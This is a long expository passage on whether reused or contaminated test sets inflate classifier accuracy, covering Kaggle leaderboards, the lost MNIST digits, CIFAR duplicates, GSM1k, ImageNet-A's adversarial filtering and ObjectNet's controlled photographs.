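A stricter test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its mistakes would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the four large competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which could not yet have been tuned on the leaderboard. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But with nearly 200,000 examples, as in the Allstate competition, even a gap of half a point is statistically significant, and the test treats submissions as independent although many probably came from the same software. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting may have occurred, but that its effects were typically below one percentage point.

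Five years earlier, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, and there are individual cases of it. In a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that scores AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboards and uses the private ones for that reason. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores.

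These reports are compatible with the 2019 results. A list of the largest gaps doesn't show how common such gaps are. A change in rank is a poor measure of overfitting because, when hundreds of teams have almost the same score, chance differences between two random sets of examples can move a team many places even if nobody has overfitted. The Higgs case is more convincing because the team described what it had done.

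### The lost MNIST digits

Kaggle competitions end after a limited time, whereas researchers reused CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade. They had used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, for even longer. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images in 1994 but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the lost images from the original archive of the US standards agency NIST. They adjusted their image-processing steps until their versions of the training images matched the official ones almost pixel for pixel, then applied the same steps to the test images.

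To check the reconstruction, they trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on the official training images. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official test images, 0.81% on their reconstructions, and 1.08% on the 50,000 lost images. The error rate on the lost images was 0.26 percentage points higher than on the official test images, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other kinds of classifier also tended to do slightly worse on the lost images, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

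This is one of the few direct measurements of how much long reuse may inflate accuracy, and the absolute difference is tiny. But LeNet-5's error rate was almost a third higher than its official one, which matters in a field where researchers compete over tenths of a point. Some of the difference may be unrelated to reuse. Half of the official test images came from only 48 Census Bureau employees, so the two sets contain different people's handwriting.

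The choices researchers had made using the official test set also worked well on the lost images. For two older methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the settings that did best on the official images also did best on the lost ones. For a simple neural network, the best size changed from 700 to 1,100 units, but all sizes between 300 and 1,100 performed about equally well on both sets.

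Lu, Nott and colleagues released a second reproduction of CIFAR-10 in *CIFAR 10.2*. It contains 12,000 more pictures from Tiny Images, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the distribution shifts in this dataset and CIFAR-10.1 to changes in how people filtered the images. A drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 could therefore also be due to reuse, shift or both. But CIFAR-10.2 adds a training set large enough to train networks on newly collected images, so researchers can study whether the new images are harder for every network or only for those trained on the old ones.

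### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that most image classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. It defined the similarity of two classifiers as the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If the classifiers made their mistakes independently, the average similarity over all 2,145 pairs would have been 0.62, but it was 0.85. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

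Similarity matters because classifiers that fail on the same images all score higher when a test set happens to contain few of those images. Picking the highest score then adds little to the increase. The student who reports the best of 100 equally good versions of a classifier overstates its accuracy by 0.75 points if the versions make independent mistakes, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.82. If the similarity is 0.97, the overstatement is only about 0.3 points.

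Mania and colleagues used the similarity between classifiers to tighten the union bound. The standard bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, that researchers can test 257,397 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with every score within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity roughly quadruples this number. If some images are easy for every classifier and mistakes on the rest are independent, the number reaches about 100 million. The classifiers don't fit this assumption exactly because they also tend to fail together on the harder images, but Mania and colleagues expected that to make the true number even larger.

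Automatic tuning also produces similar classifiers. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for good network designs on CIFAR-10, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Its 20 highest-scoring designs had an average accuracy of 96.9% and an average similarity of 97.6%, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent.

The figures of four times and 100 million apply to classifiers that researchers fix in advance. When researchers choose classifiers based on earlier scores, the calculation must include every classifier they might have tried if those scores had been different, and that number grows extremely fast. Similarity still helps, but Mania and colleagues gave no comparable figure for how many classifiers the research community could safely test.

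Having many classes may also limit overfitting from test set reuse. The coin-toss attack works well with two classes because a random answer is right half the time. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a random answer is right once in 1,000 tries, so an attacker learns much less from each score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that having more classes limits how much an attacker can inflate a score. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then showed how the maximum inflation depends on the numbers of classes, submissions and test examples.

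But this theory assumes the attacker starts out knowing nothing about the correct labels. Someone with a good classifier can often narrow an image down to a few likely classes, which brings the problem closer to the two-class case. The theory also can't explain much about MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each.

Research habits probably limit the damage too. Blum and Hardt noted that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Researchers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this description only loosely, because they can see the exact score of every failed attempt and have published improvements smaller than any sensible step size for the Ladder. Recht and colleagues suggested that the networks researchers can produce may be too few and too alike to allow much overfitting, because researchers train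 nearly all of them with similar methods on the same training images and discard any that fail to learn those images well.

### Why rankings last longer than scores

Reusing a test set distorts comparisons between classifiers less than it distorts their scores. Yadav and Bottou attributed this to researchers testing both classifiers on the same images. Suppose classifier A makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and classifier B makes 170. Their error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, each have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the two ranges overlap. But only images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If A alone fails on 40 images and B alone fails on 10, the difference of 30 is more than four times its standard error of √50, or about 7.

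Yadav and Bottou calculate that B could still be judged better at 95% confidence if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on A's own error rate widens to 0.5 points, too wide to distinguish it from B's. A test set can therefore remain useful for choosing between models long after it can no longer give a precise estimate of each model's error rate.

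This argument assumes that future images resemble the test images, but rankings have also held up on very different ones. In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet but deliberately different contents, and trained well-known ImageNet network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements from one to the next were similar. If researchers had only fitted their designs to ImageNet's validation images, there would be little reason to expect the same order on unrelated data. Because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the designs, however, the experiment doesn't measure how inflated a particular network's ImageNet score is. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues more generally that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking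 of models.

### Test examples in the training data

Near-copies of test images in the training set can also inflate a score, even the first time anyone uses the test set. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler searched for near-copies in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes and only 500 training images for each. They used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They counted 10% of CIFAR-100's test images as duplicates, about three times the share in CIFAR-10. Most showed the same photograph with a change in colour, position or scale.

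A ResNet-110 misclassified 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 26% of the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler retested six network designs with the duplicates replaced, the average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Only one pair of networks swapped ranks on CIFAR-10, and none did on CIFAR-100.

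Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, has the same problem as CIFAR. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images because they were too similar to training images, and the accuracy of the standard classifiers it tested fell by up to about one percentage point.

For language models, which learn from enormous amounts of web text, this kind of leak is a more serious concern than repeated testing. That text may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, which a model can memorise without anyone tuning it on the benchmark. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems written to match the style and difficulty of the popular benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that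 were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K.

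## ImageNet-A: natural photographs chosen because a classifier fails on them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used classifiers to select their photographs, which Recht and colleagues had avoided. They downloaded many photographs, ran ResNet-50 networks on them, and built a test set called ImageNet-A from the ones the networks misclassified. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of the normal ImageNet images in the same classes right.

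Such a test set is useful for studying how classifiers fail outside their benchmarks and whether different classifiers fail on the same photographs. It cannot show whether reusing older test sets inflated the scores on them, because a classifier will do badly on a collection of its own mistakes whether or not those scores were inflated.

### Adversarial examples with unaltered pixels

In most adversarial examples, an attacker has slightly altered the pixels of a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "natural adversarial example" for an unmodified photograph that a network misclassifies, which an attacker would only need to select.

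Anyone with a camera can accidentally take a photograph that fools a classifier, whereas an altered image requires someone to tamper with it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which images altered to fool one network tended to fool only networks of the same family. They found that the photographs in ImageNet-A fooled every family they tested.

Adversarial filtering builds a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers had already used a milder version on language benchmarks, removing the easiest questions because models could often answer them from superficial cues. Image classifiers can rely on such cues too. Cows often stand in green pastures, so a network can learn to answer "cow" when it detects grass, and it will score well as long as the test photographs also show cows on grass. Removing every image that a network gets right eliminates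 correct answers that depend on superficial cues, but it also eliminates those the network reached for good reasons, so the remaining images are far from a typical sample.

### How the filter worked

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring mistake. Calling a Persian cat a candle reveals a real fault in a classifier, unlike calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier, which reveals little. They avoided rare classes, vague ones such as "spiral", common backdrops such as "valley", and overlapping groups such as "bee", "honeycomb" and "bee house". They also left out "iPod" because iPods had changed so much since 2012.

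They then collected images for each class from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife photographs. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough because the filter would have left some classes empty.

The researchers filtered the images with two ResNet-50s, both trained on ImageNet and one trained further on the 200 chosen classes. Each network classified ten crops of every image (five overlapping sections and their mirror images). The researchers removed an image if either network labelled any crop correctly. They also removed it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which excluded images that the networks came close to classifying correctly.

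Some mistakes, such as confusion between Persian cats and lynxes, were much more common than others. To keep the errors varied, the researchers let each confusion appear at most 15 times. Graduate students then chose the final images by hand, looking for clear photographs that showed the labelled class and none of the others. They memorised the class list to do this, and the work took several months. The finished set has 7,500 images.

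The researchers gave the numbers for one class, dragonflies:

| Stage | Dragonfly images left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| After the limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so the networks had at least some success with most of them. About one in a thousand reached the final set, although the researchers said they could have picked hundreds more with more time. A score of 2% on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't mean that a classifier fails on 98% of the photographs people take. The 8,925 photographs left after filtering don't give a failure rate either, because some may be wrongly tagged or barely show the insect.

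If the limit of 15 applied to each wrong label separately, the networks gave the 1,452 images at least 97 different wrong labels, so they were not just confusing dragonflies with a few similar insects.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how unusual the images were. This metric compares two collections of images using the features a neural network extracts from them. The distance from ImageNet's validation set is about 1 for ImageNet's test set and about 50 for ImageNet-A. The researchers estimated that their graduate students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. People with less practice at the task would probably do worse.

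The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of them. It tests whether classifiers can flag unfamiliar objects, and most of the networks tested did little better than chance.

### Attempts to raise the score

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three kinds of remedy: altering the training images, adding more of them, and changing the network's design.

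| Classifier | Change from the baseline | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (baseline) | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix augmentation | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix augmentation | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Pretraining on Places365 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | Different building blocks | 14.6% |
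| Res2Net-152 | Different building blocks, more layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Vision transformer | 28.2% |

Data augmentation, which alters the training images, raised accuracy by about five percentage points at most. The best method was CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Repainting training images with the textures of artworks greatly improves accuracy on images with artificial noise or blur, but it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the classifier, slightly lowered accuracy.

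More labelled data gave mixed results. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, added about nine percentage points to accuracy, but pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, didn't help. The researchers also trained the baseline network further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 images per class, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy stayed below 2%, which suggests that the photographs don't share a simple quirk that a network can learn from a few thousand examples.

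Changes in network design helped more. DeiT-base, the best network tested, is a vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, whereas a ResNet uses convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were a promising way to improve robustness. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because DeiT's training included Mixup, an augmentation method that had added about four points to the ResNet-50 score.

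### What the networks get wrong

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring types of failure. Networks assign a class to things that share one feature with it. They label bicycles and even circles as tricycles, and calculators and keyboards as digital clocks. A few thin lines spreading from a point can be enough for a network to predict "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders.

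Colour and texture can also outweigh shape. In one example, a network confidently mislabelled a picture as "banana", then classified it correctly after the researchers changed its colours.

Backgrounds cause other errors. Networks learn to associate a whole training image with its label, so they can use anything that often appears near an object as evidence for it. The researchers found that networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Predictions could also be unstable, and networks classified different images of a swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

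These examples show that each type of failure occurs, but the researchers did not count how often. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much backgrounds contribute. They suspected that objects in ImageNet-A were smaller than usual and appeared in more cluttered or unexpected surroundings, such as a stingray on a beach.

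One study used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, to examine a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A images. The network got six of the images right. In about 70% of the others, the highlighted area did not overlap the labelled object. In one case, the network classified a stingray as a volcano with 88% confidence, mostly because of the area around the fish.

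### Cropping and zooming

If many of the errors come from what surrounds the object, removing the surroundings should improve accuracy. Li and colleagues tried this first by combining classifiers with an object detector, which finds likely objects and draws a box around each one, and then by having ten volunteers crop the objects by hand. The volunteers discarded 127 images that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even with the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that showed no ambulance.

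| Classifier | Whole image | With object detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Cropping removes background clutter, but it also enlarges the object, because the crop is resized to fit the network. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops in which the object stayed at roughly its original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlargement.

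The ResNet-50 figures are harder to interpret. This network scored exactly 0% on the original images, presumably because it was one of those used in the filter, so any change to the images could only raise its score. But cropping by hand also raised the scores of the ResNeXt and EfficientNet networks, which were not used in the filter, by 11 to 29 points.

Clutter and object size do not explain all the errors, since the best network got about 40% of the cropped images wrong. Li and colleagues also built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by removing images with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise once cropped. They cropped the rest so that each object filled about as much of the frame as in ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best network scored 49.6% on the resulting 3,286 images. Two people who had practised on the 200 classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600.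 Two other volunteers had dropped out because they could not reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet images, so the human scores come from people who were fairly good at the task.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues studied framing more systematically in *ImageNet-Hard* (2023). They resized each image to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, centred on the squares of a three-by-three grid. This produced 324 versions, some zoomed in and some zoomed out. They counted an image as solvable if the network classified at least one version correctly.

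By this measure, ResNet-50 could solve 66.7% of ImageNet-A, and AlexNet, from 2012, could solve 42.2%. But 324 tries are more than enough to guess each of the 200 classes, which would always include the right one. A fairer comparison uses only the 36 most helpful versions. ResNet-50 reached 55.7% with these, while 36 different guesses would succeed 18% of the time. Even this result depends on knowing the correct label, which is needed to pick the right answer from the 36.

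A fixed cropping rule can raise accuracy without such help. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every image and kept the centre, accuracy rose from near zero to 14.6% for ResNet-50 and from 9.6% to 24.7% for ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer. The filter's ten crops had not ruled out this improvement because they varied more in position than in scale.

Zooming works this well because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle of the frame. ResNet-50 could solve about 25 percentage points more images with zooms centred on the middle square of the grid than with zooms centred on the worst outer square. The difference was small on ordinary ImageNet images. Taesiri and colleagues warned that a new method might therefore do better on ImageNet-A by effectively zooming to the centre, without recognising unusual-looking objects any better.

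Finding the right zoom automatically is much harder. Taesiri and colleagues adapted an existing method that briefly retrains a network on each test image until it gives a confident answer across 16 altered versions of that image. With random zooms as the alterations, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1.3% for a standard ResNet-50 and from 8.0% to 13.6% for a better-trained one.

### How much follows from the selection

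The main objection to ImageNet-A is that its images were chosen because one kind of network misclassified them. Any network would score 0% on a collection of its own mistakes, however few mistakes it makes. The low scores of ResNet-50 and similar networks therefore partly result from this selection.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a clear sign of this selection. They plotted the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The plot has a sharp bend, or "knee", at the accuracy of ResNet-50, whereas the equivalent plot for ImageNetV2 is nearly straight. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 were close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on the ordinary images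 came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

This steep rise is understandable because ordinary classifiers already get about 90% of the normal images in these classes right, so one more point removes a substantial share of their remaining mistakes. ImageNet-A barely distinguishes between networks below the knee and exaggerates differences between those above it. For example, AlexNet scored 1.8% and ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, although they are about 20 points apart on ImageNet itself.

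Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models of the time. They cited a similar case from language research, an adversarially filtered test of common-sense reasoning called Swag. At its release, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues built at the end of their zooming study, is another example. They took images from ImageNet and several related test sets, including ImageNet-A, and kept those that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. After removing many doubtful labels, they had 10,980 images. CLIP scored 1.9% on them and a higher-resolution version of CLIP scored 2.0%, while AlexNet scored 7.3% and ResNet-50 scored 14.7%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP does better than ResNet-50, scoring 71.3% while ResNet-50 scores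 near zero. Which network seems more fragile therefore depends heavily on which network's mistakes the researchers collected.

Adversarial filtering also concentrates labelling errors, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the image's label is wrong. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard were still faulty after cleaning. ImageNet-A seems to have fewer wrong labels, since the volunteers who cropped its images discarded only 1.7% of them.

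Hendrycks and colleagues answer the main objection, that the filter merely collected the quirks of two particular networks, by pointing out that other networks fail on the same images. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2% and VGG-16 2.6%, compared with their usual accuracy of about 90%, and even DeiT-base, which has no convolutions, scored only 28.2%. This fits with Mania and colleagues' finding that ImageNet classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. Such transfer was not guaranteed, because in language research the examples that fooled one model had not reliably fooled weaker ones.

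The two positions are compatible. Transfer shows that the photographs were hard for a generation of networks trained on ImageNet, and the knee shows that the difficulty fell quickly as networks improved. Neither result makes 2% a general measure of ResNet-50's fragility. The drop of about 12 points on ImageNetV2 is a better measure because no classifier was used to choose those images.

### Higher scores and use in safety research

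By 2020, a very large network, EfficientNet-L2, had reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A, not far below the 90% estimated for people. It was trained with 300 million additional images from a Google collection. CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, reached 71.3% without training on ImageNet's labelled images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reported the best average among models of CLIP's type on a group of robustness tests that includes ImageNet-A.

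Researchers still used ImageNet-A in late 2026, and smaller models still do poorly on it. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 44.5% accuracy for a small version of CLIP. Further training on captioned images raised that model's ImageNet accuracy from 64.4% to as much as 66.6%, but its ImageNet-A accuracy stayed between 44.3% and 44.8%.

Writers on AI safety were interested in ImageNet-A because rare failures can matter more than average accuracy when a mistake is dangerous. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of ImageNet-A's creators, mentions self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as examples. Searching for failures makes sense for such uses, even though it can't show how common they are.

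A research agenda from the same year, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), discusses stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. It recommends that researchers build tests around such rare events and favor shifts that cause large drops in accuracy over mild ones. It also suggests, citing the ImageNet-A paper, that systems built to withstand deliberate attacks may handle unusual events better.

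The evidence for that last suggestion is mixed. Adversarial training slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A, but AdvProp, a different method that uses attacked images as extra training examples, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 38.1% to 44.7%.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, still cites ImageNet-A as evidence that standard classifiers are brittle in the real world. That description fits the networks of 2019 better than the strongest later ones. *Safetywashing* (2024), to which Basart also contributed, questions whether progress on this test should count as safety progress. Its title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as advances in safety. Across the vision models it examined, accuracy on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so developers could raise the score just by building better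 classifiers. Resistance to deliberate pixel attacks had a −41.8% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, meaning that more accurate models tended to be easier to attack.

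## ObjectNet: household objects with controlled pose, viewpoint and background

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) told workers what to photograph, and how, before any classifier had processed the results. For ImageNet-A, by contrast, a classifier determined which photographs were kept. The ObjectNet workers posed household objects in their own homes, in randomly assigned rooms and positions. Six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet, compared with a drop of about 12 points on ImageNetV2.

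Researchers disagree about how much of this drop comes from unusual poses and how much from the clutter around the objects. Because ObjectNet changes several things at once, some researchers have studied pose separately, using computer-generated images that differ only in how the object is rotated.

### Controls in a test set

Researchers in most sciences use controls so that subjects cannot succeed by exploiting accidental clues. Barbu and colleagues argued that computer vision datasets lack controls and rely on size instead. A larger dataset does not help much when all its photographs share the same biases. People post pictures on Flickr for others to see, so a typical chair stands upright in a tidy room and faces the camera. A network can then recognise chairs from their setting and pose, much as it can recognise cows from the grass around them.

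The researchers randomly assigned a background, rotation and viewpoint to each photograph, so that a classifier could infer little from them about which object it shows. For example, a kitchen background no longer helps it recognize a frying pan. They also recorded these assignments, so accuracy can be compared between rooms, rotations and viewpoints.

ObjectNet's photographs were meant to be hard only because of the objects' poses, the viewpoints and the backgrounds. According to the paper, the objects are mostly centered and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds are fairly plain.

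### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for practical reasons. Some were hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms) or alive (plants), and workers disagreed about what others were (armbands). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, for being too rare. That left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

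Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took the photographs with their phones. For each photograph, an app showed the worker ten object names, and the worker picked an object that was in the house or asked for ten more names. The app offered rarer objects more often to keep the classes about equal in size. It then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.

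Rotations are hard to explain in words, so the app showed them with an animated box. Two of its faces had labels that suited the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The box started in the object's usual position, turned to the assigned one, and then stayed over the camera picture so the worker could align the object with it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. They almost never saw a picture of the requested object, since that might have led them to choose one that looked similar.

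In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. The most common problem, at 23%, was that workers who did not have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen. Such images are very easy for classifiers to recognise. Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share premises, which would have repeated the same backgrounds. The researchers removed an image only if it clearly broke the rules, to avoid favouring objects that people recognise easily.

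ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which testers remove just before running a classifier. If an image with this border turns up in someone's training data, the test set has leaked. The researchers urged other dataset makers to adopt the same mark, because ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs had turned out to share images.

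### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet. Because all six were trained on ImageNet, they used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with it. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same classes. Newer networks did better on ObjectNet than older ones, but the gap between the two datasets did not appear to be shrinking.

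ResNet-152 classified 29% of the photographs correctly. It got 60% to 80% right for some classes, including plungers, safety pins and drills, and less than 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates.

Adaptive overfitting can explain only a small part of the 40 to 45 point drop on ObjectNet. If years of reusing ImageNet's test images had inflated the networks' scores, that inflation would also contribute to their much smaller drop on ImageNetV2. Roughly 30 of the points must therefore come from differences between the ObjectNet photographs and ImageNet's, unless the ImageNetV2 photographs are easier than the originals.

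### How much the controls explain

Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the controls. To support this, they ranked the rooms within each class by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between the best and worst ranks was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level.

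This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking conditions by their scores produces a gap between the best and worst even when the conditions make no difference. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or about 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, a score based on 41 photographs has a standard error of about 7 points, so even if the room had no effect, the best of the four rooms would beat the worst by more than ten points on average. For the three viewpoints, the gap would likewise be around ten points. With 50 rotations, each class has only about three photographs per rotation, and the researchers warned that some of these groups were very small.

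The return to ImageNet-level accuracy has the same problem, because picking the conditions with the best scores and reporting those scores is a small-scale version of tuning on a test set. It would have been safer to choose the conditions using half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half.

A second experiment tested whether a little training on ObjectNet would close the gap. As a one-time exception to their rule against such training, the researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs and tested it on others.

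| Training photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy by ten points on ObjectNet, compared with an average of about 37 points in an earlier survey of 11 other datasets. The researchers concluded that a network cannot easily learn a dataset's biases when its makers have removed most of them. Still, training on 64 images per class raised accuracy by 21 points, a substantial gain and far larger than similar training achieved on ImageNet-A. Retraining only the last layer also limits what a network can learn, because the earlier layers do not change.

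People find the photographs much easier than classifiers do. In a preliminary test, seven annotators who listed the objects in each scene were right about 95% of the time. The images they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual versions of an object or views that hid its shape.

### Whole scenes or single objects

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had been given the wrong task. ImageNet photographs often show one object from close up, and networks trained on them learn to name a single object. According to Borji, ObjectNet photographs are more cluttered and tend to contain several objects, so a network might correctly name a table when the recorded label is "teapot". Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this problem, because all five guesses may name other objects in the picture.

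To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped objects. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. The original code was not available, so Borji also ran the whole photographs through the same code as the crops. Cropping added 20 to 30 points in that comparison. The gain was larger because Borji's scores for whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues. Accuracy on bananas showed one of the clearest effects, rising from 27% to 70%.

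A gain of 10 to 15 points on the original figures still leaves the networks about 25 to 35 points below their ImageNet accuracy. In a fuller version of the study, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji estimated that even adding 30 points to the original scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points. Borji therefore agreed with the main conclusion and recommended ObjectNet as a difficult and realistic test.

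Clutter may explain less than the gain from cropping suggests. Cropping also enlarges the object, which accounted for part of the improvement on ImageNet-A too. In addition, Borji compared cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet images, but cropping might also have raised the ImageNet scores.

Taesiri and colleagues checked the claim about clutter by running an object detector on ObjectNet and ImageNet. They found more objects per image in ObjectNet, but the difference was only just statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04 at the detector's two settings. With thousands of images to compare, such a weak result suggests that the difference is small. The same test found a clearly significant difference between ImageNet-A and ImageNet.

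Accuracy on ObjectNet also depends heavily on how the pictures are cropped. Taesiri and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of ObjectNet correctly with the standard crop, and 69.6% when a picture counted as correct if any of 36 crops was classified correctly. Guessing 36 different classes at random would include the right one 32% of the time. Crops around the middle of the picture were up to 23 percentage points more accurate than crops elsewhere, which Taesiri and colleagues traced to the tall, narrow shape of phone photographs. The standard preparation for ImageNet networks shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps a central square of 224 pixels. For a 9:16 phone picture, this square covers only about 43% of the area, so an object near the top or bottom may be cut off entirely.

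### Other limits of the dataset

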